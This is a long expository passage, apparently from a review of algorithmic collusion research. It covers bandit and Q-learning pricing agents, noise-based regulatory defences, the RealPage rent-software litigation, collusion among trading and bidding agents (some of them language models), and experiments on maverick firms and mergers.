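Some pricing algorithms, called bandit algorithms, don't observe their rivals' prices. They treat each possible price as a slot machine with an unknown payout and try to find the best one. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, showed that two of them can still end up at the monopoly price.

They studied the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which gives each price a score in every round:

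score = average profit at this price so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of the round and n is how often the seller has tried this price. The second term is a bonus for prices that the seller knows little about. The algorithm always charges the price with the highest score, so it makes no random choices except to break ties.

Suppose the two sellers from the earlier example use this algorithm to choose between the high price (10 each) and the low one (6 each), with 15 for a seller that undercuts alone and 2 for its rival. Profits contain no noise. Events then unfold as follows:

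1. In the first two rounds, each seller tries each price once, because an untried price has an infinite score.
2. Both sellers now have the same records. If they happened to try the same price each time, both have seen 10 for the high price and 6 for the low one. If they tried opposite prices, both have seen 2 for the high price and 15 for the low one.
3. Identical records lead to identical scores, so both sellers charge the same price in round three. That gives them the same profit and again the same records. They move together from then on.
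4. From this point, the high price always earns 10 and the low price always earns 6. Even if the sellers began with 2 and 15, these early results matter less and less as the averages settle.
5. Both sellers conclude that the high price is better. They still test the low price now and then, but they do so in the same round, so neither finds out that undercutting alone would earn 15.

Hansen and colleagues proved that the share of rounds at the low price shrinks toward zero. Each seller believes it would lose few customers by raising its price, because its rival's price has always risen at the same time.

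Noise interrupts this at the third step. If random demand gives the sellers different records, they test prices in different rounds, and both learn that the low price earns more whatever the other charges. To return to the high price, they would have to try it at the same time repeatedly, which noise makes unlikely.

Hansen and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 91 possible prices, where the competitive price was 0.40 and the monopoly price was 0.80. In the last 1,000 of two million rounds, prices were statistically indistinguishable from the monopoly price when profit figures were clear, and from the competitive price when the figures were very noisy.

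At the competitive price, a seller in this market earns about 0.14 per round. In the least noisy setting, the random error in its profit was at most 0.1 in either direction, or about 70 percent of that profit. In the noisiest setting, it was up to 10, or about 70 times that profit. Two algorithms can thus still move together despite an error that a shopkeeper would consider large.

Two more simulations point to the timing of the sellers' price experiments as the cause. When both sellers used a simpler algorithm that picked a random price in one round out of a hundred, prices were competitive at every noise level. When one seller used UCB and the other instantly matched its price, prices were at the monopoly level however noisy the profits were, which suggests that noise has no effect if something else synchronizes the sellers' prices.

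Blurring a marketplace's published prices would do nothing, since these algorithms never use them. Making the algorithms experiment at random would be a better remedy, but it could backfire with those that punish. In the price-war simulations of Calzolari and colleagues, agents that experimented more earned higher collusive profits, probably because they learned better. The study of random exploration that Bichler and colleagues cite found the opposite. A regulator would need to know which algorithm was in use and how much randomness it already had.

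Later work also suggests that an algorithm's randomness affects whether it colludes. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) extends the proof from UCB to every bandit algorithm that makes no random choices. For algorithms that do make random choices, the result depends on how random they are and sometimes on what happens early on. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) compares four common bandit algorithms and finds lasting high prices only with UCB. Those prices were much lower when there were more than three sellers.

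A little evidence from real markets fits the theory. Hansen and colleagues studied 830 products sold on Amazon in 2014 and 2015, using swings in the number of new customer reviews as a rough measure of swings in demand. The two leading sellers charged more, relative to other sellers, for the quarter of products with the steadiest demand than for the rest. Their prices also moved together more closely for those products, though this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers did not know which algorithms the sellers used or what the products cost them.

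### Shuffling the agents' memories

Randomness can also be added to the order in which an agent learns from its experience. An ordinary Q-learning agent learns from each round once, as it happens. Consecutive rounds tend to be alike, so the rival seems to behave steadily, which makes it easier for the agents to settle on a high price together. Han (2021), in *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay*, broke up the sequence using experience replay, a standard machine learning technique. Each agent stored its last 2,000 rounds and learned from random batches of 128. It also used a small neural network in place of the table.

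In the standard simulated market, these agents mostly charged 1.47 or 1.51, close to the competitive price. In the run that Han reports in detail, the average price was 1.50, which gives a collusion index of about 0.06. When Han forced one agent to change its price for a round, the other did not react, so the agents had not learned to punish each other.

Changing which rounds the agents learned from brought high prices back. Agents that always used the latest 128 rounds charged slightly more than those with random draws. When both agents kept only the rounds in which they had earned no more than their rival, they settled on a price of 1.79, an index of 0.70. They too did not punish undercutting. The cheaper seller earns more in this market, so an agent that discards the rounds in which it out-earned its rival loses the evidence that undercutting is profitable. Han suggests that firms might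 well prefer such a rule, since many judge their results against their competitors'.

The neural network was not the main cause of the low prices, since the agents that charged 1.79 also used one. Adding random replay to ordinary tabular Q-learning also lowered prices, but a considerable share stayed high.

Deng and colleagues' later experiments also test this idea. In the standard market, deep Q-learning agents with random replay had a profit gain of about 10 percent, compared with 60 percent for ordinary Q-learning agents. The gap was smaller in two other markets, where customers always buy from the cheaper seller, at about 30 percent compared with 50 percent.

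Deng and colleagues credit random replay with part of this difference, but they did not test it separately. Another of their algorithms, PPO, does not replay old rounds at random, yet its profit gain in the standard market was close to zero. Something else about the newer algorithms must therefore also keep prices down, and random replay may be only one of several ways to do so.

### Adding noise to shared market data

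In most of these simulations, the noise came from the market or the algorithm. *Too Noisy to Collude?* (Zhang, 2025) proposes that regulators deliberately add noise to the pooled data that pricing software uses. The proposal borrows from differential privacy, a method that adds random errors to data to hide individual records while keeping overall statistics accurate. The errors follow the Laplace distribution, in which small errors are the most common but very large ones occur more often than under a bell curve. A single number, σ, sets their typical size.

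In an article for a general audience, Zhang gives the example of a gas station whose software normally reads a price of $4 at every nearby station. With moderate noise, it might read $3.94 at one station and $4.02 at another. With too much noise, it might read $10.

Zhang models a cartel as a group of sellers whose prices gradually converge. A shared algorithm gives each seller an estimate of its rival's underlying demand, with Laplace noise added, and each seller uses that estimate to calculate its own best price. A seller that overestimates its rival's demand expects the rival to charge more, so it charges more too. The higher of the two prices becomes the cartel's target, and in every round each seller closes a fixed share of the remaining gap between its price and the target.

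Suppose, for example, that each seller has no costs and sells 30 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's price. The competitive price is then $10 and the monopoly price is $15. If a seller overestimates the constant in its rival's demand as 31 instead of 30, it raises its own price by K = 1/15 of a dollar, or about 7 cents.

Zhang's theorem on delay gives the number of rounds needed for the sellers to agree:

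rounds = ln(Kσ × ln(1/f) / w) / ln(1 / (1 − g)).

Here w is the largest gap between prices that counts as agreement, f is the accepted chance that the gap is still larger than w, and g is the share of the gap that a seller closes in each round. More noise pushes the first prices further apart, so the sellers take longer to reach agreement.

Noise also harms honest sellers and their customers, so a second theorem sets an upper limit on it. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 percent sure that no seller loses more than a tenth of its profit and that customers lose no more than a tenth of their benefit from buying. In the example, the limit is σ = 10 for profits but σ = 1.67 for customers, because errors by either seller can hurt customers. The regulator must use the lower limit, which is about 6 percent of underlying demand.

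The formula gives a delay of 34 rounds for this much noise, with g = 0.1, w = 1 cent and f = 5 percent. That is about five weeks for sellers that change their prices once a day, and eight and a half hours for software that changes them every 15 minutes. Ten times as much noise, far above the limit, would add only 22 rounds, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the noise.

Even these figures overstate the delay that noise causes. Zhang presents the formula as a minimum wait, but proves only that the sellers will very probably have agreed by then. In the example, they agree within 25 rounds more than half the time. They can also reduce the noise by requesting the same estimate from the algorithm repeatedly and averaging the answers. Zhang proves that some noise always remains, but averaging 100 answers would reduce it to a tenth and shorten the wait by about 20 rounds.

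More fundamentally, the model assumes collusion instead of explaining it. The sellers move toward the target because the model's rules require it, and neither can undercut the other, so noise cannot hinder collusion by making cheating safer. Noise slows the sellers' movement toward the target, but it also raises the target, which is the higher of two noisy prices. The sellers in the example are identical, so without noise both would start at the target of $10. With σ = 1.67, the target averages $10.08.

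The upper limit on noise is the more useful part of the proposal because it does not depend on how sellers collude. It could be used in any scheme that adds noise to market data. Zhang suggests that regulators base the acceptable losses on historical data or policy goals and recalculate the limit as markets change.

### Rent-setting software and the law

In the United States, the dispute over shared pricing data has centered on RealPage, a company that sells rent-setting software to landlords. Court filings allege that the software used detailed, sensitive rent data from competing landlords to recommend coordinated rents. According to Zhang, the landlords' use of the software was not enough for a case against them. Charges came only after investigators found that 14 of them had agreed to share such data and follow the recommendations. The city of Santa Monica banned rent-setting software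 outright.

RealPage's settlement with the federal government has not ended the litigation. A group of states asked a federal court in North Carolina to reject the company's argument that the deal ends their own antitrust claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In a separate class action by renters, the settling defendants denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $359,925,000 and change their business practices, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. In November, Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court had approved that agreement.

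A law can degrade rivals' data by making them older or less detailed, but the grim-trigger model suggests that making them older does little by itself to prevent collusion. Suppose that landlords set rents monthly and the law lets their software use only rents that are at least a year old. A landlord that undercuts the others then profits for 12 months before anyone responds. With the profits from the earlier example, collusion is worthwhile if the monthly discount factor δ satisfies δ¹² ≥ 5/9, which means δ must be at least 0.952. A landlord meets this condition if it values a dollar next year at 56 cents or more today, and most companies are more patient than that.

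Less detailed data may be a bigger obstacle to collusion than noisy data. If the software sees only the average rent of ten similar landlords, a 10 percent cut by one of them lowers the average by 1 percent, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. The software also can't tell from the average who made the cut. However, it could easily get around a rule requiring noisy or averaged data if it could read rivals' current rents from public listings.

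## What does noise do to AI agents that trade or bid?

In simulated financial markets, noise stops trading agents from punishing one another, but a learning bias they share then keeps their profits above the competitive level. In auctions, bidders can collude through the random part of their bids, and tests of price levels cannot detect this collusion.

### Hiding among noise traders

A trader who knows that an asset is worth more than its price wants to buy it without revealing that. In the standard model of this problem, which Albert Kyle published in 1985, informed traders know the asset's true value, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders, so it can't tell informed orders from random ones. The more noise trading there is, the more an informed trader can buy before the price reflects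 the asset's true value.

Let v be the gap between the asset's true value and the public's estimate. Suppose that two informed traders each order β units for every dollar of v, and that the market maker moves the price by λ dollars for every unit ordered. Random orders average zero, so each informed trader earns on average

βv × (v − 2βλv) = β(1 − 2βλ)v².

Competing traders each choose β = 1/(3λ), while traders in a cartel each choose 1/(4λ). If the asset is worth $3 more than the public thinks, its price rises by $2 on average under competition but only by $1.50 under the cartel. The traders collude by trading less aggressively, so that prices reveal less of what they know.

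*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) works out an example in which v and the random orders both have a standard deviation of 1. Each trader orders 0.71 units per dollar of v when competing and 0.53 in a cartel, which raises profits by an eighth if λ stays the same. If the traders could see each other's orders, grim trigger would sustain the cartel at any discount factor above 0.53. But a cheater's best order is only about 0.27 units larger than its cartel order, roughly a quarter of the standard deviation of the noise, so cheating is very hard to detect from the total order flow.

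More noise trading does not make cheating harder to detect in this market. Tran and Yu prove that if the random orders double in size, informed traders can double theirs, the market maker halves λ, and prices stay the same. A cheater's extra order also doubles, so it stands out from the noise exactly as much as before. Noise trading can affect collusion only if something keeps informed traders from increasing their orders in proportion.

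### Price wars in quiet markets

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, adds investors who ignore news about the asset, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. The market maker tries to set an accurate price and avoid holding a large inventory. When there are many of these inattentive investors, the market maker mostly sets the price at which they will take the other side of other traders' orders. λ, the effect of orders on the price, then hardly depends on the amount of noise, so informed traders do not place larger orders when noise increases.

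Two Q-learning agents trade in this market, with a new asset in every round. Each agent chooses among 15 order sizes based on the current asset's value and the last asset's value and price, which requires a table of 46,500 entries. Dou and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and stopped each run only when neither agent had changed its strategy for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

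In the quiet version, the standard deviation of the random orders is 0.1, about a thousandth of an agent's typical order. The agents' profit gain averaged about 0.75, and they earned about 10 percent more than competing traders would. They did this with a version of Green and Porter's trigger price, which the researchers showed by disturbing the price with an unexpected random order. When that order was 0.25 percent of an agent's usual size, the agents did not react. When it was 2.5, 11.5 or 15 percent, both traded more aggressively in the next round, by about the same amount for all three sizes, and then largely returned to normal. Forcing one agent to cheat had a similar effect, and both agents lost money in the following round.

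Hiding the last price from the agents ended this collusion and reduced the profit gain to zero. This is stronger evidence for hiding information than the product-pricing experiments gave, but it applies only to the quiet market, where the agents relied on price wars.

### A learning bias in noisy markets

Price wars disappear when the random orders have a standard deviation of 100, which makes them about as large as an agent's own orders. The agents no longer react to a sudden price change or to a rival that cheats. But they still trade too cautiously because noise distorts what they learn.

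Suppose a cautious order always earns 10, while an aggressive one earns 6 or 16 with equal chance, or 11 on average. An agent starts with the correct estimate of 11 for the aggressive order and moves its estimate halfway toward each new result. If the first result is 6, the estimate drops to 8.5 and the agent switches to the cautious order. It then can't correct the low estimate unless it experiments with the aggressive order again. If the first result is 16, the estimate rises to 13.5, and the agent keeps placing the aggressive order until a bad result brings the estimate below 10. The agent is therefore more likely to get stuck with an estimate that is too low than one that is too high. Noise changes the profit on a large order more than on a small one, so this bias is strongest against aggressive trading. The real agents moved their estimates only 1 percent of the way toward each new result,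 but they eventually stopped experimenting.

Each agent's mistake benefits the other, because cautious trading by one leaves the price more favorable for both. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and contrast it with the "artificial intelligence" of the price wars. Because this behavior involves no punishment, it may not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition, though it would under Fish and colleagues' definition.

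With many inattentive investors, the simulations gave these average results per round:

| Standard deviation of random orders | What keeps profits high | Profit of each agent | Result for inattentive investors | Result for noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | price wars | 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | learning bias | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | learning bias | 54.5 | +16 | −125 |

More noise changed how the agents colluded but did not stop them. Price wars were the main mechanism when the standard deviation of the noise was below about 3, and the learning bias was the main one above about 20. Profits dipped between those two levels, and beyond the dip, adding noise increased the profit gain again. The model's formulas imply that each agent would earn about 49 under competition and 55 in a perfect cartel, and the average stayed above the competitive level at every amount of noise tested.

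The two mechanisms also respond differently to other defenses. Making the agents less patient reduced collusion in the quiet market but had almost no effect in the noisy one, where there was no threat of punishment. With few inattentive investors, only the learning bias produced collusion, whether noise was low or high. Dou and colleagues warn that restricting an algorithm's memory or complexity could prevent price wars but make the learning bias worse.

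Tran and Yu found the bias in their own Q-learning traders, which ended up 86 percent of the way from competition to a cartel although no rival reacted to cheating. Forcing one trader to cheat raised its profit by 23 percent of what a competing trader earns in a round. Agents that cared only about the current round traded even more cautiously. The bias went away when agents also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed. In a noisy market, better learning may therefore promote competition more than extra noise would. In a quiet market, rivals in these experiments reacted to cheating, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

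A regulator that created noise by trading would also have to pay for it. In the model, noise traders' losses grow with the square of their typical order size, so the losses in the table rise from 20 to 125 when the orders become two and a half times as large.

### When traders don't know how noisy the market is

The noise in these simulations stayed constant throughout each run. Varying it could have a different effect, according to *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty* (Banerjee and Malikov, 2025). In the paper's single-round version of Kyle's model, the variance of random orders is either 1 − d or 1 + d times its average, with equal probability. The market maker knows which, but the two informed traders do not.

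This uncertainty makes trading more expensive. On quiet days, when there is little noise, the market maker knows that a large order probably comes from an informed trader, so it moves the price sharply. The extra cost on quiet days exceeds the saving on noisy ones, so all informed traders place smaller orders. Colluders cut back more than competitors because each also considers how its orders hurt the other. As their orders shrink, the market maker reacts even more sharply on quiet days, and the colluders cut back again.

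For traders who know the asset's value exactly, Banerjee and Malikov derive

colluders' total profit / competitors' total profit = 3(1 − d²)^(1/4) / √(2(√(9 − 8d²) + 1)).

Without uncertainty, colluders earn 6 percent more than competitors, rather than an eighth more, because the market maker now adjusts λ to their behavior. The advantage disappears at d = 0.68, where the variance on noisy days is about five times that on quiet days. At d = 0.9, colluders earn 13 percent less than competitors.

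An exchange that kept the amount of noise unpredictable might therefore discourage collusion better than one that added a steady amount. Banerjee and Malikov point out that publishing reliable figures on noise trading could make collusion more attractive. In their model, though, the market maker correctly anticipates how colluders trade. If it mistook them for competitors and set prices accordingly, the colluders could earn at least as much as competitors just by placing the same orders. Secret collusion might therefore remain profitable no matter how uncertain the amount of noise is.

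The model also shows why high profits are weak evidence of collusion in such markets. A better guide is how much prices reveal about the asset's value. On average, a price leaves a third of the variance in that value unexplained under competition and half under collusion, regardless of the uncertainty about noise.

### Bids that rise and fall together

Markets can work well even when traders make random mistakes, but only if the mistakes are independent. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data or built on the same model may make the same mistakes. In an auction, shared mistakes can transfer money from the seller to the bidders.

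Suppose two bidders compete in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each bids $40 or $60 with equal probability.

- If they choose independently, at least one bids $60 in three auctions out of four, and the seller receives $55 on average.
- If they always make the same bid, the seller receives $40 half the time and $60 half the time, or $50 on average.
- If they always make opposite bids, the seller receives $60 every time.

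Each bidder's own record looks the same in all three cases, with half its bids at $40 and half at $60. The seller is paid the higher bid, so it earns more when the bids differ. Colluders therefore gain by bidding alike and lose by taking turns bidding high. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the seller's average revenue when bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1 as 2/3 for independent bids, 1/2 for identical bids and 3/4 for opposite bids.

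Xu and colleagues prove that no test of a single bidder's record can detect this collusion. A test that wrongly flags 5 percent of honest bidders will also flag exactly 5 percent of these colluders, however many bids it examines. The proof requires the shared random part to be new in each round. If it carries over from one round to the next, each bidder's own bids show a detectable pattern.

The bidders could generate the same random adjustment without exchanging messages during the auctions if they shared a secret key in advance and combined it with public information, such as the auction's number. Two companies that use the same AI model might make partly matching adjustments by accident. Learning can also produce correlated bids. In *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), two learning algorithms with equal values for the item each bid, on average, as an equilibrium predicts,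 but their bids were highly correlated.

The scheme is unstable if bidders adapt to it. When a rival raises or lowers its bid by a known random amount, a bidder does best to follow only half of that change. If both keep adjusting in this way, the shared random part of their bids shrinks to zero. The scheme therefore lasts only if bidders keep to it against their own interest or fail to notice that they could do better. It doesn't rely on threats, so adding noise to what bidders see of one another would not weaken it.

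### Would outside noise break the correlation?

Independent noise weakens the correlation but does not eliminate it. Suppose the random parts of two bids are identical and bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 1. The auctioneer adds a separate bell-shaped error to each bid, with standard deviation τ, and the winner pays the altered bid. The correlation falls from 1 to 1/(1 + τ²), and the seller's loss compared with honest bidders under the same noise is

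(√(1 + τ²) − τ) / √π.

Without added noise, the loss is 0.56. Errors as large as the bids' own random part (τ = 1) reduce it to 0.23, and errors twice as large reduce it to 0.13. At that size, the auctioneer's errors often decide who wins, so the object may go to a bidder that values it less. Adding noise to market data instead would do nothing against bidders that share a key, because they need only the auction's number.

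Noise from the agents themselves looks more promising. Xu and colleagues created 60 agents by giving 20 language models from 19 developers three different prompts each. The agents bid for 200 rounds at each of five temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The researchers then removed the part of the bids that public information could explain and measured the correlation in what remained. At a temperature of 0.3, agents using the same model had an average correlation of 0.053, while agents using different models had practically none. At temperatures of 1 and above, the correlation between agents using the same model also disappeared.

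By the bell-curve formula, a correlation of 0.053 would lower the average winning bid by only about 1.5 percent of the standard deviation of the bids' random part. Even at a temperature of 0, the estimated correlation was just 0.070, and too uncertain to rule out zero. The models were also mostly small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The experiment makes accidental correlation plausible but gives little reason to think it costs sellers much.

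Comparing bidders can reveal correlated bids, but honest bidders' bids may be correlated too. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from 39 bidders in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Many pairs of bidders were strongly correlated, often because one operator lawfully ran several bidding identities. A screen that wrongly flags no more than 5 percent of honest pairs would have to ignore correlations below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on how it filters the data. Five colluders who kept their correlations below 0.50 could still take about 4.6 percent of the seller's revenue. The researchers suggest that regulators instead count a market's independent decision-makers. On one day, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators.

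### Judging a defense by its prices

A regulator that tests a defense only by its effect on price levels would miss correlated bidding, because each bidder's average bid stays the same. It could also mistake a change in the benchmark for a change in behavior. Tran and Yu had pairs of language models trade in Kyle's market with different amounts of noise. Two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, hardly adjusted their orders. Yet their score on a collusion index based on order size rose from −5.10 (far more aggressive than competition) with little noise to 1.37 (beyond a full cartel) with four times as much. An observer could conclude that reducing noise had ended collusion, although neither trader had ever reacted to the other.

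Tran and Yu test for punishment directly by copying a running market, forcing one agent to cheat in the copy, and comparing the rival's next moves in the two versions. Qwen3-8B traders told to punish cheating did so when they could see each other's orders. When they saw only the total order flow, noise caused false alarms, their response to real cheating was no longer distinguishable from zero, and cheating was profitable. Noise therefore had the effect the theory predicts on agents that relied on punishment.

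The same test distinguished two pairs of pricing agents whose prices looked identical. The researchers trained one small model against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. When each model was paired with a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. The first type ignored a 10 percent price cut, so cheating would have been profitable. The second matched the cut, which made cheating unprofitable in four of nine training runs. Noise that concealed price cuts might disrupt the second pair's high prices, but the first pair did not respond to price cuts anyway.

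## Do maverick firms really restrain prices?

A single firm that refuses to collude can hold prices down for a whole industry, and competition authorities have opposed mergers to keep such firms independent. Laboratory evidence supports this practice only in part. In experiments, an unusually competitive newcomer lowered prices only where the existing sellers had been colluding, and an ordinary profit-seeking newcomer lowered them about as much. Sellers also have reason to buy out a maverick, though they do not always succeed.

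### The least willing seller

Darai, Roux and Schneider (2019) recount in *Mergers, Mavericks, and Tacit Collusion* how Continental Airlines twice tried to raise US air fares in early 2000, by $20 to $40 per round trip. Five large rivals promptly matched the increases, but Northwest did not, and the others withdrew theirs. Some days later Northwest raised its fares by a similar amount, and this time all the big airlines followed.

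*Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion*, by the law professor Jonathan Baker (2002), uses the airline industry to explain how one firm can restrain the prices of the others. When coordination is incomplete, prices are above the competitive level but below the monopoly level. The firm least willing to raise prices further then sets the limit for all, so losing that firm matters more than its market share suggests.

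The grim-trigger model shows how this can work. Take the two sellers from the example of noisy market data, whose competitive price is $10 and whose monopoly price is $15. If both charge a price with a collusion index of x, each earns 25(2x − x²) more per round than by competing, and a cheater gains a further 28.125x² once. A seller with discount factor δ keeps to the price if

x ≤ 50δ / (28.125 − 3.125δ).

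Suppose one seller has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other only 0.3. The patient seller would keep to $15, but the impatient one would undercut any price above $12.76, so that is the highest price the pair can sustain. Making the patient seller more patient doesn't raise this limit. If the impatient seller's discount factor rises to 0.4, the limit rises to $13.72. If an investor as patient as the first seller buys the impatient one, the limit rises to $15, although the market still has two sellers.

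Baker therefore considers how a merger affects the maverick's incentives, as well as how many firms remain. Northwest's change of mind shows that those incentives can also shift without a merger.

### Rival definitions

Baker defines a maverick by its effect, as a firm that constrains coordination. The US merger guidelines of 1992 instead described mavericks by their incentives, as firms with "a greater economic incentive to deviate from the terms of coordination" than most rivals (reported in Bromfield and Olczak, 2018, *The Role of the Maverick Firm Concept in European Commission Merger Decisions*). Under the European guidelines of 2004, a firm can qualify through either a history of disrupting coordination or characteristics that give it different interests from its rivals.

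The economist John Kwoka modeled mavericks formally in 1989. In his model, each firm chooses how much to produce based on a guess about how its rivals' output will respond. A maverick's guess leads it to produce more than an otherwise identical firm would. Kwoka showed that a merger is more likely to be profitable if it absorbs a maverick, because total output then falls further and prices rise more.

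*Coordinated Effects in Merger Review* (Loertscher and Marx, 2021) bases an exact definition of a maverick on whether firms would choose to join a scheme for dividing the market. Suppose three suppliers compete for 12 contracts. The strongest wins eight and earns 3 per contract, or 24 in total, while the other two win two each and earn 6 apiece. If they stopped competing and divided the contracts equally, each supplier would get four and could earn 5 per contract, or 20 in total. The weaker suppliers would join, but the strongest would refuse because it would earn less than before. It might accept if it were given five contracts, which would earn it 25.

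In this example, the largest firm blocks the scheme, but the mavericks that authorities identify are usually small, so the definitions can point to different firms in the same market. An advantage of Loertscher and Marx's test is that an analyst can apply it before any firm has cut its price. They find that the risk of market division also depends on competition from outside the group, how similar the group's members are, and how much power buyers have.

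### Competitive people in small markets

A firm might also act as a maverick because its managers like to beat their rivals. Engel and Ockenfels, in *Maverick* (2020), tested this idea on people, mostly students. Participants first made 32 choices about dividing money between themselves and a stranger. Rivalrous participants gave up some of their own money to get further ahead of the stranger, selfish ones cared only about their own money, and generous ones gave some up to help the stranger. Only 12 of 88 participants were rivalrous.

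A few days later, the researchers formed 31 markets of three people each. In each of ten rounds, two people chose how much to produce while the third watched the price and total output. The third then joined for another ten rounds, which the first two had not expected. Nine of the newcomers were rivalrous, 11 selfish and 11 generous. Production cost nothing, and the price was 100 minus total output. Two competing sellers would produce about 33 each, and three would produce 25 each.

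On average, the type of newcomer made no difference. Output was close to the competitive level both before and after entry, whoever joined. A difference appeared only when Engel and Ockenfels took account of how competitive each market had been beforehand. Their regression implies these results for markets where the first two sellers had colluded perfectly:

| Newcomer | Output per seller | Price | Collusion index |
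|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 18.4 | 45 | 0.80 |
| Selfish | 22.2 | 33 | 0.34 |
| Rivalrous | 22.1 | 34 | 0.35 |

Prices were much lower with a selfish or rivalrous newcomer than with a generous one, but the rivalrous newcomer lowered them no more than the selfish one did. In markets that were already competitive, a rivalrous newcomer did not increase competition.

Another comparison did show an effect specific to rivalrous newcomers. The researchers predicted each original seller's output from its trend in the first ten rounds, adjusted for the third seller. Only the sellers facing a rivalrous newcomer produced less than predicted, by about 2.4 units in rounds 11 to 19. The effect faded after round 16 and was not statistically significant when the researchers included the final round.

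Rivals might retreat in this way because a firm known to be competitive is in effect committed to high output. In Engel and Ockenfels's model, a newcomer that values a lead over its rivals as much as its own profit produces 33.3 units, and rivals that know this cut their output to 22.2 each. The newcomer earns 741 per round instead of 625, and each rival earns 494. The price falls only from 25 to 22, because the rivals' cuts offset most of the newcomer's extra output.

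The experiment had only nine rivalrous newcomers. Every market gained a seller, so it does not show what happens when an existing maverick leaves. Original sellers who had chosen similar outputs did not significantly retreat from a rivalrous newcomer, which suggests that a well-established agreement is harder to disrupt.

An earlier experiment by Li and Plott, which Engel and Ockenfels describe, suggests that a temporary maverick disrupts collusion only temporarily. Eight people bidding for eight items had learned to collude perfectly. The experimenters then secretly made two of the items worth more to some bidders for two rounds. Those bidders stopped colluding and a price war followed, but the group eventually colluded again.

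### Why a cartel might buy its maverick

Darai and colleagues let participants change the market themselves by merging their firms. They recruited 148 people in Zurich and put them in groups of four sellers. In each of 50 rounds, every seller chose a price from 0 to 100, and 300 simulated customers bought from the cheapest. Sellers had no production costs. In the main version, they had two minutes after every ten rounds to propose mergers. The buyer in a merger paid nothing for the other firm and then set prices for both, and the two owners shared later profits equally.

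The average market price was 23 with four sellers, 11 with three, 44 with two and 99 with one. In the main version, 19 of 23 markets ended as monopolies, though the paper's description of its sessions implies that this version had only 16 markets.

Sellers made more merger offers when market prices were low, and sellers that had undercut their rivals received the most. A seller whose prices had averaged 10 below its rivals' received about 0.19 more offers per merger phase. But price-cutters were no more likely than other sellers to accept an offer, and more profitable sellers were less likely to. A full monopoly would earn 30,000 per round, or 7,500 for each of the four original owners. An independent seller would earn more than 7,500 if it could serve the whole market alone at any price above 25.

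The offers suggest that colluders think a maverick is worth acquiring. Authorities that try to protect competition by preserving a maverick must therefore also stop its rivals from buying it, and anyone who planted a maverick among AI agents might face a similar problem. Sellers also merged for other reasons. In another version, sellers could chat before setting prices, and nearly all charged the monopoly price of 100. In five of those seven markets, sellers still merged into a monopoly, often because they feared that collusion would break down in the final rounds.

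Removing a maverick is harder when someone has to pay for it to leave. In Engel and Ockenfels's market, three competing sellers earn 625 each per round. If one leaves, the other two earn 1,111 each, or 486 more, even if they keep competing. Together they could afford to pay the third seller 625 per round to leave, but neither would pay that much alone, and each would prefer the other to pay. Engel and Ockenfels let the original sellers offer to buy out the newcomer. As their theory predicted, no buyouts occurred.

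A maverick changes this calculation if its departure would restore full collusion. In the model, each rival earns 494 per round when facing the rivalrous newcomer, while two perfect colluders earn 1,250 each. One rival could pay the newcomer to leave, matching the 741 it earns per round, and still come out 15 ahead.

### The critics

The antitrust lawyer Dale Collins (2023) teaches students that the maverick is "a very ill-defined concept" with a "know it when you see it" quality. Whether a firm is a maverick may depend entirely on its current managers' strategy. Critics suspect that regulators apply the label to whichever small firm they want to protect. Truth on the Market's *Merger Lore* complains that there is "always a reason to block a merger", and that for small firms the reason is the loss of a maverick.

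T-Mobile is a disputed example of a maverick. In 2011 the US government opposed AT&T's attempt to buy it, arguing that the deal would remove an independent, low-priced rival. Truth on the Market (2019) argued that T-Mobile introduced 4G later than its competitors, so it was selling an inferior product at a lower price. On this view, a low price is evidence of a maverick only if it puts pressure on rivals' prices.

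The economist Eric Fruits makes a more basic objection in *Inevitable Monopolies and More Maverick Madness* (2020). If all firms face the same costs and demand, each has the same incentive to undercut, so nothing explains why only one would be the maverick. A model that gives one firm different costs or a taste for competition assumes what it is meant to show. Fruits adds that the price-cutters in Darai and colleagues' experiment may not have understood that merging was the best strategy, or may have thought they were unusually good at picking prices.

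The experiments partly answer this objection. Engel and Ockenfels measured rivalry before the markets opened, so they did not apply the label after the fact. Darai and colleagues identified price-cutters before observing who received offers, but did not explain why those sellers cut prices. Models with unequal firms start from an assumption, but regulators can check it, for example by looking for spare capacity or low costs. Where regulators can't identify a maverick, Baker would fall back on the traditional presumption against mergers that make a market highly concentrated.

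The European Commission appears to use the maverick label sparingly. Bromfield and Olczak examined 274 merger decisions from 2000 to 2013 that raised competition concerns. The Commission considered whether a maverick was involved in 22 of them and established that one was in only five. Those five firms had an average market share of about 9 percent. In 2006, for example, the Commission let T-Mobile Austria buy tele.ring, a small operator that priced aggressively, only after the companies agreed to sell some of tele.ring's assets to a competitor.

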